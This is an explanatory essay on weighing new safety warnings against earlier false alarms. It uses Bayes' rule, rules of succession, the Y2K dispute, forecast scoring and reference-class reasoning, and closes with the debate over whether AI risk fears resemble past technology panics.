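# How to judge whether a new safety signal differs in kind from earlier false alarms

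## What is a false alarm, and what would a different kind of signal be?

A safety signal is information suggesting that a hazard may be present, or larger than people believed, before anyone has confirmed it. Examples include a blip on a missile-warning screen and a cluster of odd symptoms among patients who take the same drug. Often no disaster follows, and the people who receive these signals have to decide how much weight to give that history when the next one arrives. The problem occurs in asteroid tracking, drug safety, military warning, intelligence work and, more recently, the testing of AI models. Usually people disagree about whether the new signal is just like the old ones, and a little probability theory helps to clarify what each side is claiming.

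### Four outcomes and Bayes' rule

An alarm may or may not sound, and the hazard may or may not be present, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit is an alarm when the hazard is present, a miss is a hazard with no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm when the hazard it warned of is absent. The fourth outcome, correct silence, is no alarm and no hazard. It is by far the most common outcome where hazards are rare, but people rarely record it.

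Suppose that a hazard is present on 1 occasion in 1,000. That figure is the base rate: how often the hazard occurs in a stated set of cases, before anyone counts the new evidence. A detector catches 90% of the hazards. It also sounds on 5% of safe occasions, and this 5% is its false-positive rate. Over 100,000 occasions the results should look like this:

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent | Total |
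|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 4,995 false alarms | 5,085 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 94,905 correct silences | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are true, about 1.8%. Statisticians call this share the predictive value of the alarm. People often confuse it with the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe occasions on which the detector sounds. Here the false-positive rate is only 5%, yet 98% of the alarms are false.

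Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single alarm. In its odds form the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the hazard is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hazard is present than if it is absent, so for this alarm it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. An alarm multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 18, giving 18 to 999, or roughly 1 to 55, which is again a probability of about 1.8%. The hazard is now almost eighteen times as probable as before, but it is still very probably absent. If the alarm stays silent, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 95%, which lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

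A detector that works exactly as its designers intended can produce a long unbroken run of false alarms. This detector sounds about fifty times in a thousand occasions, which contain one hazard on average. If the alarms are independent of one another, the chance that all fifty are false is 0.982 to the fiftieth power, or about 41%.

Better detectors have the same problem. *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, in Scientific American, gives the example of a blood test that never misses a disease and wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people. If 1 person in 1,000 is ill, a positive result still means only about a 9% chance of having the disease. The article also describes how Welsh police ran face-recognition software on about 170,000 football fans during the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 of them as possible persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were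 wrong. On these figures, it wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd, yet 93% of its alarms were false because so few of the fans were on the police's list.

### Reliability, truth and action

Suppose a fire alarm that has gone off fifty times without a fire goes off again. Whether the alarm is broken, whether there is a fire this time, and whether to stay in bed are three questions with different answers, so answering one doesn't settle the others.

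A source's hit rate and false-positive rate show how reliable it is over many occasions. Whether the hazard is real tonight depends on the base rate as well as the source's reliability. Whether to act also depends on how disruptive it is to respond and how much harm could result from ignoring a real hazard. In the worked example, the detector meets its specification and the hazard is 98% likely to be absent, but getting out of bed may still be the right decision. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American points out, and people put up with them because a false alarm is a small inconvenience and a true one may save their lives.

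A warning can also be correct when its source has a motive to exaggerate. If a consultant sells repairs, that is a good reason to discount what he says about the need for them, but the pipes may still need repair.

### Stronger, or different in kind?

A signal differs in kind from earlier alarms when its cause or evidence is so unlike theirs that their track record no longer predicts whether it is true. A signal can be much stronger than earlier ones without meeting that test.

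The same detector might also have a loud setting, which sounds for 60% of hazards and 0.6% of safe occasions. The likelihood ratio of a loud alarm is then 100, and the probability of a hazard after one is about 9%, five times the probability after an ordinary alarm. The loud alarm is a stronger signal, but the 0.6% comes from the detector's history of sounding on safe occasions, so its strength is still estimated from the old record. Someone who says "it has never been this loud before" is arguing for a higher likelihood ratio based on that same record.

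Suppose instead that the kitchen smoke detector has sounded fifty times for burnt toast, and tonight a neighbour phones to say she can see flames through the window. The household can't use the fifty false alarms to estimate how often the neighbour is wrong. She may be mistaken or joking, so they would have to judge her reliability from other evidence, especially any earlier calls she has made. To claim that a new signal differs in kind is to claim that the old false-alarm rate doesn't apply to it and that its reliability must be estimated separately. The new signal could still be false, and it might even be less likely to be true than the old ones were, because the new source might be less reliable.

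The record can also stop applying because the setting has changed, even though the detector has not. Scientific American gives the example of a patient who comes to a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever. The blood test is the same one that misleads when doctors give it to people at random, but the disease is far more common among people with that rash and fever. If the detector in the worked example is moved to a place where the hazard is present on 1 occasion in 20, the likelihood ratio is still 18, but the alarm is now true about 49% of the time. Using the old figure of 1.8% would be wrong by a factor of 27. The choice of which earlier alarms to include in the comparison therefore matters a great deal and needs its own justification.

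### Sorting the alarms that came to nothing

All of this assumes that someone has correctly classified the past alarms as true or false. That is easy for a fire, but for many other hazards the record contains only a warning and the absence of a disaster. Several different sequences of events could have produced that record.

Suppose engineers warn that a dam will give way in the spring floods, but the valley stays dry all spring. If the dam was sound, the alarm was false. If the dam gives way two years later, the warning was premature, because the engineers were right about the hazard but wrong about the date. If the dam held only because they drained half the reservoir in March, their response averted the disaster. If a crack had run most of the way through the wall when the rain happened to stop, it was a near miss, though villagers who saw only the dry valley may take it as proof that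 the dam was sound. If nobody has inspected the wall since, the warning is still unresolved.

Only the warning about the sound dam is a false alarm. If a response removed the hazard or luck kept it harmless, the hazard still existed when the warning was issued, so the warning was a hit. A premature warning is a false alarm to someone who asked only about this spring, but a hit to someone deciding whether to build a house below the dam. An unresolved warning can't yet be counted as either. Anyone who counts every warning that wasn't followed by a disaster as false will underestimate the predictive value of warnings, while people who issue warnings are tempted to count all such cases as disasters averted.

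### The year-2000 problem

The best-known dispute of this sort is over the year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K. From the 1960s programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1980s, the story goes, the British retailer Marks & Spencer turned away a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as one in 1900. By the late 1990s forecasters were predicting power cuts, failed banks and worse at midnight on 31 December 1999, but very little happened. Estimates of worldwide spending on checks and repairs range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but none is well founded.

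Verdicts on Y2K have differed ever since, placing it under three of the headings above. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. USINFO (2000) quoted Bruce McConnell, director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, as saying that the work of millions of people had averted a crisis. Martyn Thomas called the episode a near miss in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

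Thomas had led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K consulting business, so he had a stake in the answer, but his examples are specific. In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to the last day of 1999, and the security system would let nobody in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same thing in 1998, and the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. These tests establish that the faults existed, but not how much harm they would have done, since shutting down is a safe way for a reactor to fail, and staff could have fixed many of the other faults in minutes by resetting a date.

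One fault that slipped through is harder to wave away. A program called PathLAN, which nine British hospitals used, began in January 2000 to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from prenatal tests, and some whose pregnancies were at high risk of Down's syndrome heard that they needed no further testing. The program did not crash or print an absurd date. The error came to light because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies. Quiggin's preferred policy for most systems was "fix on failure", which means waiting for a system to break and then repairing it, and that policy depends on someone seeing the break. (He made an exception for a few critical systems that have to run without interruption.)

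The quiet night in countries that had made thorough Y2K repairs is nearly worthless as evidence. One would expect it equally if the repairs had worked or if there had been little to repair, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Quiggin saw that this suited the people in charge, because an official who backed a full repair programme could credit it with any quiet outcome, while one who argued for waiting would take the blame for any failure. The informative cases are the places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Eastern Europe largely ignored the problem, as did great numbers of small firms and schools. Serious trouble was rare in all these places too. Quiggin also argued that the answer was visible in advance. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported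 a critical system failing in 1999, so by that ratio one would expect none in 2000.

Ross Anderson reached a similar view in *The Millennium Bug* (1999), three weeks before 1 January 2000, so hindsight can't explain it. Anderson, a computer security researcher, sat on the committee that surveyed Cambridge University's roughly 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose equipment ranged from hospital devices to particle accelerators. The survey found real bugs, and the university patched or replaced some systems, but none of the bugs would have seriously disrupted its business if ignored until January. Anderson also noticed that some British companies were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing, so one side had to be wrong.

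Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that did little still did more than people think. Thomas cites estimates that in 1999 Italy spent about $97 on the problem for every telephone line, against $195 in the United States. (The Americans had begun years earlier, so the figures for that one year probably understate the gap.) Late starters also benefited from the work of early ones, because by then manufacturers had corrected their products and the tools for repairing code had become very cheap. John Koskinen, who ran the American government's effort, said in remarks published by the Co-Intelligence Institute that about a year of testing had established that lifts had no problem, and after that no one else needed to test them. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), which defends the repairs, adds that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things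 broke. Some failures also went unreported. The senators counted 32 countries that had declared no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them.

In reply to the main points, Quiggin argued that Italy was full of computers and that, on the standard account, countries with old machines and old code should have suffered most. He added that if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking, no country could have relied on another's work. If they could, Australia could have saved much of its estimated A$12 billion by doing as Italy did. This last argument seems right for Australia, but not for every country, since someone had to check the lifts first.

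Much of the disagreement over "the Y2K warning" disappears once it is separated into several warnings. One was that software for accounts, billing and records would get dates wrong. That was true, and repairs made before or after the date change dealt with most of the problem. Another was that chips embedded in machinery would fail in large numbers. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, analysts had projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2% to 3% of them would fail, but after tests in the last quarter of 1999 the prediction was 0.001%. That alarm was false, and the testing that showed it was false was part of the cost of preparing for Y2K. A third warning, that failures would spread from one system to the next until ordinary life stopped, was at the least badly exaggerated. Thomas himself grants that systems turned out to be less tightly linked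 than people had feared, and that suppliers and headline-seekers had inflated the threat.

There were also small near misses. At four in the morning on 1 January, the instruments that measure runway visibility at British airfields shut down because their date did not match their master computer's. The night was clear and no one was flying. A related warning, that the clocks in some Unix operating systems will run out in 2038, has yet to be tested, though the senators did not expect widespread trouble from it.

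The people who warned about Y2K also differed in how confident they were. In July 1998 Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and the chance of no measurable damage to the economy at 20%. He thought 5% was enough to justify a contingency plan. If a forecaster issues many warnings like that one and judges the odds correctly, about nineteen in twenty will not be followed by serious disruption. Anyone who cites Y2K as a reason to doubt a new warning therefore has to say which Y2K warning they mean, and how probable its author said the disaster was.

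## How far should past false alarms lower belief in a new warning?

Suppose a source has issued ten warnings and all were false alarms. Someone who knows nothing else about the source can roughly estimate the chance that the eleventh is true using the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Under this rule, after n false alarms and no true warnings, the chance that the next warning is true is 1/(n + 2). After ten false alarms, that is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

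### Where the 1 in 12 comes from

Let p be the share of the source's warnings that would turn out true in the long run. Laplace's starting assumption is that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the share is p, a run of n false alarms has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That is tiny when p is large and close to 1 when p is very small, so the run shifts belief towards the small values. The average of p after the shift is

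∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Eric Neyman gets the same answer without calculus in *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession*. Applied here, his proof uses twelve random points on the edge of a circle. Two of them are labelled Z and P, and the edge is coloured green from Z clockwise to P. The green fraction represents the unknown share of true warnings. The other ten points are the ten warnings, and a warning is true if its point lies on green. All ten were false, so none lies on green, which means the green part is just one of the twelve arcs between neighbouring points. The eleventh warning is a new random point, equally likely to land on any of the twelve arcs, so its chance of landing on green is 1 in 12. Z and P account for the 2 in the formula, which has the same effect as adding one true warning and one false one to the source's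 record.

For rare hazards, 1 in 12 is probably too high. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that the rule's starting assumption makes a probability between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare edge cases. In the earlier worked example, only 1.8% of the detector's alarms are true. The rule's estimate after ten false alarms, 1 in 12, is more than four times that rate. After fifty, the estimate falls to 1 in 52, or 1.9%, which is close to the true rate.

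Laplace's assumption also leaves no room for a source that is never right. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes how Haldane dealt with this in 1932. His method compares two theories, that the source's warnings are always false and that some unknown share of them is true, as Laplace supposed. Suppose the two theories start out equally likely. Ten false alarms in a row are certain if the source is always wrong, but have a 1 in 11 chance on Laplace's theory. The odds are then 11 to 1 that the source is always wrong, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it is sometimes right. If it is sometimes right, the next warning has a 1 in 12 chance of being true, as before. The overall chance that the next warning is true is therefore 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 144.

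The same ten false alarms therefore support an estimate of 8% or 0.7% that the next warning is true, depending on how plausible it initially was that the source is never right. Someone who gave that idea only a 10% chance would end up at nearly 4%. The difference grows when more future warnings are considered. The chance that at least one of the next eleven is true is 1 in 2 on Laplace's assumption and 1 in 24 on Haldane's.

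All these figures assume that the warnings come from one unchanging process. Statisticians call the outcomes of such warnings exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect how probable the record is. The assumption fails if the source has improved since its early mistakes or if the hazard has been growing. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, quoted by Wagenmakers and colleagues, stressed that such figures rest only on the count of cases and that other knowledge can change them. That knowledge would include good evidence that the eleventh warning is unlike the first ten.

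### What did the warner claim?

The rule of succession uses only the number of warnings, but what each one claimed can matter more. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Kat Woods, 2022) illustrates this. A boy shouts on two consecutive days that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and there is no wolf. The villagers decide that he is an alarmist. On the third day he shouts the same thing, the villagers ignore him, and a wolf eats them all. If the boy's 5% was exactly right, the villagers should have expected two days without a wolf, since the probability of that was about 90%.

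To see how much a longer record should count, suppose a listener starts with even odds between the theory that the warner's stated probability is correct each time and the theory that there is no hazard at all. Ten warnings then pass without incident.

| Probability stated each time | Chance of ten non-events if the warner is right | Belief in the warner afterwards | Chance that the next warning is true |
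|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 45% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 11% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | practically nil |

After ten false alarms, belief in the person who said 2% each time falls only from 50% to 45%. Belief in the person who said 90% falls to almost zero. Someone who said 20% each time has lost so much trust that their eleventh warning should worry a listener no more than the eleventh from someone who said 5%.

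The comparison is crude because there are usually more than two theories. Someone who warns ten times of a 90% chance of harm, and is wrong each time, may have noticed a real hazard and exaggerated it. Those ten false alarms almost rule out the 90% figure, but they are only weak evidence against a true risk of 2% each time.

A claim that gives disaster a low probability also takes a long time to test. If a theory puts the chance of disaster at 2% each time, it would take about 35 non-events in a row to halve the odds that the theory is right, and about 146 to bring it down from even odds to a 1 in 20 chance. Few people who warn of disasters have a record that long. Ross Anderson made one such forecast, putting the chance of serious disruption from the year-2000 bug at 5%, and a single quiet New Year was barely evidence against it.

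### The doctor and the drug

The blogger Scott Alexander defends cautious people against this kind of dismissal in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the drug is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg, again without harm. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

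Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" isn't a failed prediction when the thing doesn't happen. The doctor was right at the time that no one had shown 250 mg to be safe, and he never said that it would kill.

Alexander's other main example is the war in Ukraine. Some commentators had argued that people who feared escalation were proved wrong, because Vladimir Putin did not start a world war when the United States supplied HIMARS rocket launchers, ATACMS missiles or F-16 jets. Alexander compares the theory that each new weapon carries a 2% chance that Putin uses a tactical nuclear weapon with the theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds between them should lower their belief in the 2% theory only to 48.5% after three new weapons without a nuclear strike (0.98³ ÷ (0.98³ + 1)). He makes the same complaint about opponents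 of SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, who had argued that earlier fears about smaller models came to nothing.

These examples work in different ways, although Alexander doesn't distinguish between them. In the Ukraine calculation, the risk is 2% every time, and past false alarms are weak evidence against it because the claimed risk was so small. In the drug example, each dose is bigger than the last, so the next one may be more dangerous than any the patient has survived.

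### Rising and constant risks

A search for a lost letter shows how a run of failures can make the next warning more likely to be true. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if so it is equally likely to be in any drawer, so the chance that it is in the first drawer is 10%. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both figures are 33%, since only one drawer remains.

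By Bayes' rule, if the desk has n drawers and the chance that it holds the letter starts at L, the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer after i empty ones is L/(n − iL). This chance rises with each empty drawer because the denominator shrinks. The searcher is therefore right to grow more hopeful about the next drawer even while losing confidence that the letter is in the desk at all.

The same arithmetic applies to unpleasant discoveries. Falk and colleagues take an example from a Graham Greene novel in which a rich man invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel. Five crackers contain cheques for two million Swiss francs, and the sixth contains a bomb, unless the bomb is a hoax. Suppose the chance of a bomb is one half. The first guest then runs a 1 in 12 risk. If five guests pull their crackers safely, the chance that there was ever a bomb falls to 1 in 7. But the last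 guest's risk has risen to 1 in 7, so the five safe draws should not reassure him.

If the risk is the same at every step, each safe step can only lower the estimated chance of harm at the next. If it is equally likely that every step carries a 2% risk and that there is no hazard at all, the chance of harm is 1% at the first step and 0.9% at the eleventh, after ten safe ones. How far past false alarms should lower belief in a new warning therefore depends on whether each safe step brings the hazard closer or carries the same risk as the one before.

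Alexander puts ageing in the rising group because a person's chance of dying within the year increases with age, whatever pundits have said about him before. He admits that he got this wrong when he dismissed warnings in 2024 about President Biden's mental decline partly because similar warnings in 2020 and 2022 had seemed mistaken. He estimates that a man of Biden's age has roughly a 4% chance each year of developing dementia, so after two years without checking, there was about an 8% chance that something had changed, regardless of the earlier warnings.

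### Can such a warner ever be wrong?

If "it might happen this time" never counts as a failed prediction, it is hard to see how anyone who keeps saying it could be refuted. Some of Alexander's readers complained that he had assumed the point in dispute, that the danger would arrive sooner or later. The search problem partly supports their complaint, because a searcher who starts out certain that the object is there stays certain. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Falk and colleagues discuss, Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. If he allows no chance of being mistaken, he is as sure of this after finding five busts empty as he was before.

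Alexander replies with the example of a character called Penny Panic. Before every election, she warns that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. They win, and it doesn't happen, but she repeats the warning at the next election. He thinks people should stop listening to her, because there is no reason to think the chance rises with each election until it is certain. They should start with a fixed chance per term and change it only when they get new evidence. Penny's warning may count as evidence at first, but its weight should depend on her record. Suppose a listener who thinks the danger is negligible meets Penny, who puts it at 90%, and splits the difference at 45%. By the calculation in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09% after three uneventful terms. If Penny had said 2%, those three terms would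 hardly have reduced her credibility.

A warner's loss of credibility alone should not lower belief in a hazard below its base rate. When Penny loses all credibility, the listener returns to the estimate he had before he met her, which need not be zero. Alexander says the same about Fidel Castro: if a pundit announces that Castro is about to die and he doesn't, one should return to the actuarial table. In terms of Bayes' rule, a worthless warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the base rate unchanged. A warning should push belief below the base rate only if the warner is more likely to sound the alarm when there is no hazard than when there is one. False alarms can also show that the base rate itself was too high, but only to the extent that the hazard had real opportunities to appear and didn't.

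Readers also asked how many safe doses the patient would have to take before the doctor should admit that the drug was harmless. The answer depends on where the doctor expected the harm to be. Suppose he is 99% sure that one of the next thousand steps in dosage will be lethal, and thinks each step equally likely to be the one. After 500 safe steps he should still be 98% sure. After 990 he should be at about even odds. Safe trials count as evidence of harmlessness as they use up the range in which the warner expected trouble, and most of the effect comes near the end. A warner who won't name a range has made a claim that no trial can touch. (The doctor could also do better than wait for a death. A blood test after each dose would tell him more than the patient's survival does.)

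Alexander's answer succeeds against people who treat every uneventful step as a refutation. It also explains why Penny deserves less patience than the doctor. But it relies on knowing which risks rise, and people disagree about that in the hard cases. Toxicology settles the matter for drugs, and life tables settle it for old age. No comparable data exist for Putin's patience, and one reader argued that each threat he failed to carry out had made the next weapon safer to send. Penny could claim that every term weakens the courts a little further, in which case the risk she warns about is also rising and her record counts for less. Checking either claim requires separate evidence about the hazard, not just a count of warnings.

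Claims that something will "eventually" become dangerous also need scrutiny. Alexander points out that even water is toxic at a high enough dose, but that is no reason to worry about a glass of water. A dangerous level matters only if people are likely to reach it, and a long series of safe steps is decent evidence about whether they will.

### Keeping score

In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, the researcher Katja Grace considers how false alarms should affect a warner's reputation. Disasters are so bad, she argues, that people should warn of them even while they are improbable. Most such warnings will therefore be false alarms, even if the warner judges the odds perfectly. But a warner who can always say "I only said it was possible" can excuse any number of false alarms. Several people have asked Grace whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. She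 knows of no one who did, but she thinks that rushing to say so wrongly accepts that a single false alarm would be shameful.

Her remedy is to collect the predictions that a person or movement has made and score them properly. A common method is the Brier score. For each prediction, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average over all predictions is the score, and lower is better. Here are the scores of three people who each give the same probability every time:

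| Probability stated each time | Score after ten occasions and no event | Score after fifty occasions and one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.794 |

The score immediately separates someone who says 90% from someone who says 2%, whom it barely penalises. Grace wants that distinction, and the villagers in the parable failed to make it. The score is much worse at separating a careful forecaster who says 2% from a complacent one who says 0%. The 0% forecaster is slightly ahead until the event happens, and even afterwards the 2% forecaster leads by only 0.0004. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% to something that then happened. But that penalty comes only after the disaster, so it can't help anyone decide whom to believe beforehand.

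A fair record would also have to include the times when the person saw no cause for alarm. Otherwise it leaves out the dangers they missed, and a forecaster who never gives a warning can't be scored.

The larger difficulty is that most warnings come without a probability. Woods adds that even when the warner gives one, the media tend to turn it into a certainty. A reader of Grace's essay suggested that scoring would encourage people to make predictions that are hard to prove wrong, for instance by giving no timetable. Another replied that nobody should trust such a person anyway, and that a string of unfalsifiable claims gives no reason to start. This is sound advice about vague people, but following it would also mean dismissing many honest warnings from engineers and doctors who aren't used to giving odds.

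When a warning gives no probability, critics and defenders can each supply the one that suits them. Suppose someone said ten times that a disaster "could" happen, and none did. If "could" meant a 50% chance each time, belief in that person should fall from even odds to about 0.1%, but only to 45% if it meant 2%. What the person recommended or did at the time can narrow the range. A shepherd who asked the village to pay for one night watchman may have thought a wolf fairly unlikely, but one who sold his whole flock presumably thought the risk was higher.

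## Which earlier alarms should a new one be compared with?

The calculations so far started from a given list of earlier alarms, but careful people can draw up different lists for the same new alarm.

Suppose a gas sensor goes off at a chemical plant while workers are repairing a pipe. The plant's log shows 20 earlier gas alarms, none caused by a leak. The sensor is a new model that has sounded 10 times at other plants, once because of a real leak. A safety inspector knows of 4 alarms during pipe repairs at other plants, and leaks caused 2 of them. The new alarm shares a feature with each group, but nobody has a record of alarms that share all three features. The manager, the sensor's maker and the inspector can each quote a true figure and reach a different conclusion.

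### One case, many classes

A reference class is the set of earlier cases someone uses to estimate a new one. The English logician John Venn described the trouble with such classes in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures could be true at once. If John Smith is English and has consumption, the estimate of whether Madeira would help him depends on which class is used. Any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, whose rates can differ.

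The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who discussed this as the problem of the reference class, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is often good advice. An insurer estimating how long a 40-year-old smoker will live does better with figures for 40-year-old smokers than with figures for everyone. But the advice doesn't help John Smith if nobody has counted English people with consumption in Madeira. Narrower classes also contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the new case, whose outcome is still unknown. At the plant, the inspector's class is arguably the most relevant, but it has only four members.

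The theory that a probability is a frequency in some class faces the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main theories either face a version of it or avoid it only by saying too little to guide anyone's decisions. He thought that part of the puzzle goes away if every probability is relative to some condition. The chance of a leak given the plant's log can then differ from the chance given the pipe repairs without contradiction, because they are answers to different questions. He conceded that this doesn't settle which of them to act on.

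According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can limit the problem of choosing a comparison group when someone predicts many individual cases at once, but they can't solve it for a single case. Someone facing one unusual alarm therefore can't find out which groupings work, as a hospital can when it predicts outcomes for thousands of patients.

### The outside view

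The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. Someone taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan and its obstacles, while someone taking the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics from past cases, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

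Kahneman's own example is a team he joined in Israel to write a school course on decision making. The members guessed that they would finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they guessed, Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, although his guess a few minutes earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's.

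In a McKinsey Quarterly account, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence for the method. He claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". He then adjusts the estimate for details of the case. To guess a woman's height, for example, he would start from the average for women in her city, then raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

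The method has worked best in fields where the class is fairly obvious and someone has already collected the data. Planners of large construction projects use it to correct their estimates, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to use it alongside the usual methods. Collins reports in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and that decision makers used such records for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram.

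Few people would dispute that a new railway belongs with other railways, but they often disagree about which class a safety warning belongs to, and can pick the one that suits them. The plant manager, who wants to keep production going, will probably prefer the log with no leaks in it. Forecasters call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own. *Inside/Outside View* mentions a related complaint, that people have stretched the phrase "outside view" beyond its original meaning. *Inside vs. outside view* lists Daniel Kokotajlo among the critics. He proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase and name the method they mean. Someone who calls an opinion "the outside view" may be making a loose analogy seem as reliable as a forecast based on railway statistics.

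One safeguard is to choose the class of earlier alarms before looking up its false-alarm rate. Another is to ask whether the person choosing the class would have accepted it if its record had supported the opposite conclusion.

### Combining three classes

If no class of earlier alarms is clearly the right comparison, an estimate can draw on several. The estimates in this table use Laplace's rule, which adds one true alarm and one false one to each class's record. The weights are one person's judgement of how closely the new alarm resembles each class.

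| Reference class | Real leaks | Estimate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier alarms at this plant | 0 in 20 | 1/22 = 4.5% | 0.5 | 2.3 points |
| The same sensor at other plants | 1 in 10 | 2/12 = 17% | 0.3 | 5 points |
| Alarms during pipe repairs | 2 in 4 | 3/6 = 50% | 0.2 | 10 points |
| Weighted average | | | | about 17% |

Reporting only the 17% average hides how much it depends on a few cases and on the choice of weights. More than half of it comes from the class with the smallest weight, which has only four cases. If one of that class's two leaks turned out to be a paperwork mistake, the average would fall to about 14%. Swapping the largest and smallest weights would raise the average from 17% to about 31%.

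The weights have a clear meaning if each is the probability that the new alarm behaves like the alarms in that class. The weighted average is then the overall probability of a leak. This also shows what kind of evidence could justify the weights. Suppose two sensors sounded together this time. In the records, that happened in 2 of the 20 alarms at this plant, 3 of the 10 from the same sensor elsewhere and 3 of the 4 during pipe repairs. Multiplying each weight by these shares (10%, 30% and 75%) and rescaling so that they add up to 1 gives new weights of about 0.17, 0.31 and 0.52. The estimate rises from 17% to 32%. (This assumes that, within each class, double alarms are no more likely to be true than single ones. If they are more likely to be true, the estimate should be higher still.)

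Knowing the causes can also justify the weights. If repairs often loosen the joints that leak, that is a reason to trust the inspector's class despite its size. A forecaster who has combined the same kinds of classes many times can test which weights would have given the best scores. For a single case with no such history, the weights are a judgement, and the best a forecaster can do is state them before seeing the result and show how much the result changes under other reasonable weights.

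### Is AI another technology panic?

At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo gave a common reason for not fearing that AI will destroy humanity. She said people had once thought that everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Her reference class is past panics about new technology, which, like the plant's log, contains many alarms and no disaster of the kind feared.

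A month later a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many contributors worry about AI, examined those panics one by one. Victorian doctors had speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains drove passengers mad, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. Fear of electricity followed real deaths, including that of John Feeks, a New York lineman killed by a supposedly low-voltage wire. Thomas Edison then stoked fear of alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse was selling. The writer found nobody credible who had claimed that either invention would end the world. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would do so, and a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop it creating a black hole. But physicists agreed that it was safe, whereas some of the most cited researchers in AI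 say that AI could cause human extinction.

The writer is right that a false alarm about madness on trains is weak evidence of how often warnings of extinction are true, just as false alarms about toast are weak evidence about gas leaks. But the writer admitted that the search was not exhaustive, and it missed a case that would help the sceptics. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working towards the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. This was an expert's warning that a technology could end the world, and it was false. His colleagues settled the question by calculating that the reaction could not sustain itself.

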